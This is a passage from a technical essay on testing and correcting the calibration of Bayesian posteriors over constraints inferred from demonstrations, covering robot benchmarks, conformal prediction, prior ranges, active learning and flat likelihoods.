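The true limit for Half-Cheetah is −3 in every run. Liu and colleagues repeated each robot experiment with five random seeds and each highway experiment with three. The repeats show how much training varies, but they don't provide the population of constraints that a calibration test needs. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) used the same limit for simulated cheetah and ant robots before the benchmark did.

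A fixed constraint also makes it easy to tune a method to the answer. The method of Anwar and colleagues includes a term that pushes the network towards classifying states as allowed, and the weight on this term acts much like a prior on how much is forbidden. Papadopoulos and Vouros used the method as a baseline and tuned such a weight separately for each task to improve the trade-off between reward and true cost. This tuning helps make the comparison fair, but on a real site nobody has the true cost to tune against, so the results don't show whether the method would be suitably cautious without such tuning.

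### States that training has already explored

Most of these methods alternate between training a policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to separate the policy's trajectories from the expert's. Early in training, the policy may run far past −3, and the next adjustment lowers $\phi$ there. Training repeatedly corrects the network in the region where the benchmark's violations would occur, although it doesn't reveal which states are truly forbidden.

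The tester then evaluates the final policy on the same task with the same reward. The policy mostly stays close to the expert's behaviour because it was trained to match it. On a new task, a planner could enter states that neither the experts nor any training policy visited, where training never corrected the network's output.

Zhang and colleagues object to this kind of exploration because the policy may break real constraints while it learns. Exploration also complicates a calibration test, because the training policies visit some undemonstrated states and never reach others. The tester should log where the policies went and score the undemonstrated states they never reached separately.

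### Reward and caution

A cautious posterior tends to lower both the violation rate and the reward, but a badly trained policy can do the same. On Blocked Walker, a method called GACL, which builds the constraint into the reward as a penalty, had no violations and a feasible reward of 28. VICRL had a violation rate of 7% and a reward of 93. A maximum-entropy method that learns a single constraint had 19% and 127. The three inferred constraints may differ in strictness, or the policies may differ in how well they were trained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even a correctly learned constraint may not produce a policy like the expert's, because training is sensitive to its settings.

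Papadopoulos and Vouros report results with the same ambiguity from a button-pressing task for a simulated car. VICRL had a cost of 34.7 and a reward of −14.1, against 70.1 and −3.8 for SafeQIL. A standard learning algorithm without any constraint reached a reward of 11.7, so the task was learnable. They conclude that VICRL tends to over-constrain the policy in complex tasks. That is plausible, but unstable training under an accurate constraint could produce the same cost and reward. Comparing VICRL's predicted probabilities with the simulator's true hazards would help distinguish the two explanations.

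### Scoring the full map

These benchmarks could still be used to test calibration, because the simulator contains the true constraint and a tester can label any state without running a policy. Getting those labels is the main obstacle on real sites. For each robot, Liu and colleagues already plot VICRL's learned cost against position in an appendix, next to a histogram of the positions the policy visited. A tester would only need to turn the cost into a stated probability and score it against the known limit, especially where the histogram is empty.

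The tester would still have to decide which states to score. The ant's state has 113 numbers, and most random combinations of them describe impossible poses. The tester could instead record states from policies trained without constraints on a variety of other rewards, since those states are physically possible and don't depend on the answer.

A full map of one task also can't replace a population of tasks. The four grid maps contain 196 cells in total but only four independent constraints.

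### Transfer to new rewards and bodies

Transfer tests come closer to what is needed, because a new task takes the policy to new states. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from the ant, then used it to train a point-shaped robot that earned reward for moving in a circle and an ant with two disabled legs. On the original task, a baseline adapted from imitation learning did as well as their method. On the new robots, the baseline still had no violations, but it earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though each episode ended at the first violation. The baseline had forbidden far too much, which the scores on the original task hadn't shown.

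Lindner and colleagues found a similar hidden difference in their grid worlds. Their imitation baseline, which chose the best demonstrated policy for each new reward, matched their method exactly on the original task and on new goals, but became unsafe when they changed how the agent's moves worked. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang et al., 2025) compares inferring a constraint with adding a correction to the reward. The correction needs less data but may not keep a policy safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint reduces this problem. *ILCL* (2025) reports violation rates and rewards in 18 newly created environments across three tasks.

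With several tasks, the equal-score argument applies only to probabilities in states that none of the policies enter, so it covers fewer states with each new task. But each task still shows only whether a probability was high or low enough to change a decision. A new task may also test the same strong evidence again. For example, the point robot's circle has a radius of 10 around the origin, so it crosses the limit at −3.

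Lindner and colleagues' grid experiments also have a real population of constraints, which the robot tasks lack. The researchers drew the goals, restricted cells, costs and limits at random for each of 100 seeds. A tester could run a Bayesian method on worlds generated the same way, after replacing the limits on how often the agent may visit a cell with outright bans.

### Violation rate as the final goal

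A constraint posterior is useful mainly because a planner can apply it to other tasks and use it to trade risk against reward. The violation rate on one task is weak evidence of how well the posterior will work for either purpose. If a robot will only do the task it was tested on, though, violation rate and reward are the right final check, because errors about rooms it never enters do no harm.

A violation rate would be more informative if reported with the rate the posterior predicts, as in the path tests described earlier. VICRL nearly produces this prediction already, since $1-\prod\phi$ is the probability that a trajectory breaks the constraint if the steps are independent. Averaging it over the policy's trajectories would give a predicted violation rate with very little extra computation. But the independence assumption could make this prediction much too high, especially over the 1,000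 steps of a Half-Cheetah episode.

### Changes that would reveal miscalibration

Three changes would be enough, and the existing tasks and scores could stay alongside them.

1. **Draw a new constraint for each run.** The benchmark should publish the distribution that the constraints come from, and some of them should lie where the reward gives the policy no reason to go. For the ant, a forbidden patch at a random place on the floor would do. Researchers should tune their methods on separate draws.
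2. **Save the stated probabilities and score them against the truth.** The test states should be the same for every method, and nobody should use the true constraint to choose them. The results should separate bypassed states from uninformed ones, and states that the training policies visited from those they didn't.
3. **Add a new reward after inference.** The planner uses the saved posterior to plan for this reward, and the tester compares the predicted and actual frequencies of forbidden states along the planned paths.

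Drawing new constraints is the only change that takes much time. Liu and colleagues report 2 to 4 hours for each robot run, so their five seeds take 10 to 20 hours per task. If all the labels in a world depend on one boundary, detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 126 worlds, or roughly 250 to 500 hours per task and method, plus the time to train a new expert for each world. The runs can go in parallel, but it makes sense to start with small grid worlds, which would take far less time.

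## Correcting a posterior that fails the test

A failed test shows that the posterior's probabilities are wrong, but the right correction depends on the cause. The best clue to the cause is the pattern of gaps between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies.

| Pattern of failure | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps even in synthetic worlds that match the program's assumptions | A bug, a poor approximation or too few posterior samples | Repair the program |
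| Gaps at bypassed states that shrink with more demonstrations | Wrong rationality | Refit the rationality, or rescale with labels from similar states |
| Gaps at one kind of bypassed state that grow with more demonstrations | Wrong reward | Correct the reward for that kind of state |
| Gaps mainly at uninformed states | Wrong density in the prior | Estimate the density from past environments |
| Gaps beside inferred obstacles or visited floor, or on paths but not in single states | No clustering in the prior | Estimate the clustering from past environments |
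| No labels for uninformed states, so no test there | Unknown | Report a range over plausible priors |

Repairing the program comes before anything else, because the other remedies assume that it computes the posterior it is meant to compute.

### Rescaling with labels from one region

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a corrected one, using a rule fitted to labelled states. A simple rule multiplies the odds of every state by the same factor. Suppose the true density of forbidden cells is 40% instead of the assumed 20%, as in one of the synthetic tests. The program gives z a probability of 0.205 after three detours, while inspectors find that 41% of cells like z are forbidden. Multiplying the odds by 8/3 corrects the probabilities for both z and x, although nobody inspected any cells like x.

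The correction carries over because the same error, the wrong density, affects both cells. Suppose instead that the density is right, but the labels come from bypassed cells in an east wing with an uneven floor. The program gives these cells a probability of 0.940, but only 66% are forbidden, because workers avoid many of them only for the floor. The engineer therefore divides all the odds by about 8. In the west wing, the floor is even and the program's original probabilities were right. The correction lowers the probability for x there from 0.940 to 0.664, and for z from 0.205 to 0.031. A planner with a threshold of 0.05 would now enter cells like z, a fifth of which are forbidden.

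Rescaling assumes that states with the same stated probability are forbidden equally often in both regions. This assumption can fail even within one building, because a stated 0.3 may come from a low prior raised by weak evidence or from a prior of 0.3 with no evidence. Fitting separate corrections for bypassed and uninformed states helps with this problem, but not with differences between wings.

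An engineer can test whether a correction carries over to other regions by fitting it in one withheld region and computing the calibration gap in a second, with and without the correction. If the correction widens the gap in the second region, the cause of the original error was local to the first, and the engineer should drop the correction. The second region has to differ from the first in the ways the target region does, such as floor, workers and tasks. A correction fitted in a wing with an uneven floor would pass the check in another such wing, but that would be little evidence that it works in the target region.

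Rescaling also leaves the sampled constraints as they were, so the path risks computed from them don't improve.

### Estimating the prior from past environments

Changing the prior also corrects path risks. If cells are independent, the engineer can reweight the existing samples instead of running the inference again. Moving the prior from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the weight of a sampled constraint with $k$ forbidden cells by $(8/3)^k$. On a large grid, a few samples would carry nearly all the weight, so a new run is safer.

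The new value should come from records instead of another guess. Suppose an engineer has inspection records for 16 past warehouses, where the share of forbidden cells averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.12 between warehouses. The standard error of the mean is 0.03, however many cells each warehouse has. But the prior should include the spread between warehouses, because the next one could easily differ from the mean by 0.12.

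In a simplified version, the next warehouse has a density of either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability. Each cell still starts with a 0.25 probability of being forbidden. If one cell is found to be forbidden, the higher density becomes more likely, and the probability for every other cell rises to 0.34. Evidence about a few cells can therefore change the probability in cells that the demonstrations give no information about, but only through a link between cells that the engineer learned from other warehouses.

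Clustering can be estimated from the same records. If a fifth of cells are forbidden independently, both cells are forbidden in 4% of neighbouring pairs. In the earlier example with clustered obstacles, the figure was 15%.

One easy mistake is to calculate the density of forbidden cells from unvisited cells only. If workers visited 500 of 1,000 cells and 200 of the unvisited cells are forbidden, the density among unvisited cells is 0.4, but the prior should be 0.2. Starting from 0.4 would count the lack of visits twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihood. Another easy mistake is to treat the program's own posteriors from past warehouses as records. In uninformed cells, those posteriors equal the prior they started with, so averaging them gives the old guess again.

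Demonstrations from many environments cannot replace records either. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) infer rewards from experts who acted in several versions of an environment. In their simplest example, the experts know which of two doors has a tiger behind it, so they never stop to listen at the doors. Their demonstrations would not reveal the penalty for listening, however many versions were included, and the researchers specify a separate prior for it.

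To test an estimated prior, the engineer can leave out each warehouse in turn, estimate the prior from the other 15 and compute the gap in the one left out. This shows how well the prior works for another warehouse of the same kind, but not how well it would work for the first hospital.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each cell a set of possible labels, which can be "allowed", "forbidden" or both, instead of correcting the posterior's probability. To build 90% sets, the tester scores each labelled cell by one minus the probability that the posterior gave to its true label, then takes roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. A new cell's set contains every label whose score is no higher than that percentile. If the new cells come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, their sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, however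 bad the posterior is.

The states a planner enters usually have a different distribution from the labelled ones. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) correct for this by weighting each labelled case's score by how common such cases are in the target distribution relative to the labelled one. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, over 5,000 random splits. Under a simulated shift, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8%, or 91.0% when they estimated the weights.

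Their guarantee requires the same rule to produce the labels in both distributions, so it doesn't apply to the uneven floor. It also requires the labelled distribution to cover every kind of case that occurs in the target. For undemonstrated states, this second condition is usually the one that fails, because the easiest labels to get are near the demonstrated routes.

Suppose a tester has 500 labelled cells, 490 bypassed and 10 uninformed, but half the cells the planner enters are uninformed. Each uninformed label then gets a weight of 25 and each bypassed label about 0.5. The formula for unequal weights given earlier puts the effective sample at about 39 labels. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives a bound for the particular set of labels a tester has, rather than for an average over sets. Under that bound, the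 effective sample is only 20. The loss can be much smaller if the underrepresented states are also rare in the target. In Pournaderi's example, they make up about 1% of the target and have a weight of 21, but the effective sample shrinks only by a factor of about 5.

With too few uninformed labels, the method stops giving useful answers. It reserves some weight for the new cell itself, as if that cell had an infinitely bad score. If the tester has four or fewer uninformed labels in this example, the reserved weight exceeds 10%, and every uninformed cell gets the set "allowed or forbidden". That set rules nothing out, so it cannot be wrong. Capping the weights can remove this protection. Tibshirani and colleagues capped the class probabilities used to estimate one set of weights, because about 2% of cases would otherwise have had infinite weight. The cap was harmless in their data, but where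 overlap is truly missing, a cap gives confident sets with no guarantee.

*Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) presents a method that avoids estimating the weights directly. This helps when states have many dimensions, but it doesn't provide labels for states that lack them.

The 90% is an average, which is a problem for planning because the sets could be right for every bypassed cell but for only 80% of uninformed ones. The guarantee also assumes a target distribution fixed in advance, but if the planner uses the new sets to choose its routes, the states it enters depend on the labels. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that such feedback needs a different weighting.

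### Reporting a range over priors

When nobody can label the uninformed states, the engineer can run the inference under several plausible priors and report the results as a range. In the three-route example, the engineer could vary the prior for each cell from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Prior | x after 3 detours | z after 3 detours | x after 30 detours | z after 30 detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.102 | above 0.999 | 0.130 |
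| 0.2 | 0.940 | 0.205 | above 0.999 | 0.252 |
| 0.4 | 0.977 | 0.407 | above 0.999 | 0.473 |

After three detours, the probability for z covers nearly the same range as the prior, while the probability for x varies by only 0.10. After thirty, the disagreement about x is gone and the disagreement about z is slightly wider. Reporting only a single figure of 0.205 for z would hide that remaining disagreement.

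Economists use this approach for models that are *set-identified*, meaning that even unlimited data would narrow the unknown only to a set of values. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, replace the part of the prior that data can't revise with a class of priors, which gives a class of posteriors. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies the check to a model of the oil market. For the effects of an oil supply shock, the range over priors was close to the ordinary posterior, so the data determined the result. The paper also reports that in some other applications, much of the apparent information came from the prior.

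Deciding which priors are plausible is difficult. If the class included every prior, the range for z would run from 0 to 1. A class can also be too narrow, which is easy to overlook. The range above comes from varying the density while keeping the cells independent, so it misses the 0.715 that clustered obstacles would give. Past environments are again the best guide to how far density and clustering vary.

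A range can be tested once some cells are labeled. If the lower ends average 0.10 over a group of cells and the upper ends average 0.41, the fraction of those cells that are forbidden should fall between the two averages. A very wide range will always pass, so the tester should also report the width.

The planner also needs a decision rule for when it has a range of probabilities. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study such decision rules for setting interest rates. One minimises the worst-case expected loss, and another uses regret, the loss relative to the best available choice. Simple versions of the two can disagree about whether to enter z. Suppose entering z saves the robot six minutes and breaking a rule is as bad as losing 20. On average, entering gains 4.0 minutes if the probability of breaking a rule is 0.102, but loses 2.1 if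 it is 0.407. A worst-case planner stays out. A planner that minimises its largest possible regret enters, because that regret is 2.1 minutes if it enters and 4.0 if it stays out.

### Asking for new evidence

If the choice depends on which prior is right, it may be worth asking someone, but an answer has value only if it could change the plan. With the same time savings and losses and the prior of 0.2, entering z gains 1.9 minutes on average. If the robot knew whether z was forbidden, it would enter only when z was open and gain 4.8 minutes on average, so the answer is worth 2.9 minutes per trip. For x, with the same saving, an answer is worth only 0.4 minutes, because the robot will almost certainly stay out anyway.

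Researchers who learn rewards from demonstrations already choose questions this way. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses them by how much the policy could lose. In its grid example, a method based on uncertainty alone kept asking about states from which the robot couldn't avoid a certain type of cell, so the answer made no difference. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) chooses demonstrations by the information they provide about regret.

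These calculations rely on the probabilities that are in doubt. If the program wrongly gave z a probability of 0.01, an answer would seem worth 0.14 minutes, so nobody would ask the question. Computing an answer's value under every prior in the range and reserving some questions for random states both reduce this risk.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) applies active learning to constraints. The method represents the constraint as an unknown function that is positive where states are forbidden, and models that function with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Each round has four steps.

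1. Find the points where the demonstrated paths press against the constraint. The conditions for an optimal path reveal these points and the direction of the boundary there.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to them and sample several possible constraint functions.
3. On the boundary of each sampled function, find the point where the process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the best route between them would probably press against that point, and request a demonstration.

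They compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated wheeled robot and three obstacle shapes, the method correctly classified 99.56% to 100% of 2,500 random points, compared with 94.92% to 99.12% for random starts and goals. For a simulated drone, the figures were 99.19% and 94.23%. Most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles.

That is good evidence that the method finds the boundary with fewer demonstrations, but not that it is better calibrated, because Qiu and colleagues report only whether each point was classified correctly. Their simulated demonstrations came from the same kind of optimiser that the inference assumes. Once the settings of a Gaussian process are fixed, its variance depends on where the boundary points are but not on the values observed there. The stated uncertainty therefore shrinks after each request whether or not the model is right.

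The effect of new demonstrations on miscalibration depends on what caused it. Suppose the engineer requests three trips on a new task where the route through z has weight 3 and the alternative has weight 1, and all three avoid z. The odds that z is constrained rise by a factor of 64, and the range of posteriors across priors narrows from 0.102–0.407 to 0.880–0.978, so a wrong prior matters much less. But if the route through z crosses uneven floor and is no better than the alternative, the odds should rise only by a factor of 8. With the prior of 0.2, the program's posterior is then 0.943 when the correct probability is 0.673. The request has turned an uncertain but calibrated posterior into one with a gap of +0.27.

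Asking an inspector directly about z avoids this problem, since the answer doesn't depend on a model of how workers choose routes. Requested demonstrations make more sense where inspection is impossible, for example when the constraint is a custom that people follow but can't describe.

### The limit set by a flat likelihood

More demonstrations of the same tasks can't always help. The likelihood is flat between two constraints $C_1$ and $C_2$ if every possible set of demonstrations $D$ is equally probable under both. Then

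$$\frac{P(C_1\mid D)}{P(C_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(C_1)}{P(C_2)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid C_1)}{P(D\mid C_2)}=\frac{P(C_1)}{P(C_2)},$$

so the odds never move from the prior, however many demonstrations there are. This is the part of the prior that Giacomini and Kitagawa replace with a class of priors.

The data can't show that the prior is wrong, either. A prior assigns the demonstrations probability $\sum_C P(C)\,P(D\mid C)$, and moving weight from $C_1$ to $C_2$ leaves this sum unchanged. Two priors that differ only in this way predict every withheld trip of the same tasks equally well. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes the general case, a set of priors that the data can't distinguish.

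Bypassed states can have the same problem. In the earlier example where a route passes through cells a and b, a ban on a, a ban on b and a ban on both all have the same likelihood. As the number of detours grows, the probability that a is forbidden tends to $1/(2-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the prior for each cell. This limit is 0.53 for a prior of 0.1 and 0.63 for a prior of 0.4. The demonstrations would look the same if walls in such buildings always stood at b and never at a, but the correct probability would then be 0.

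The likelihood for cell z is nearly, but not exactly, flat. With x closed, a free demonstrator would use z about once in 101 trips, so about 70 trips that avoid z would double the odds that z is closed. For a cell that a free demonstrator would use once in 10,000 trips, doubling the odds takes about 6,900 trips, so the likelihood is flat for most practical purposes.

Calibration in such states therefore depends on labels from outside the demonstrations or on similarity to environments where someone has collected such labels. A few labels can be enough to choose between priors. Suppose an inspector checks 20 uninformed cells, chosen at random and far enough apart to belong to different obstacles, and finds eight forbidden. That result is about 500 times as likely at a density of 0.4 as at 0.1.
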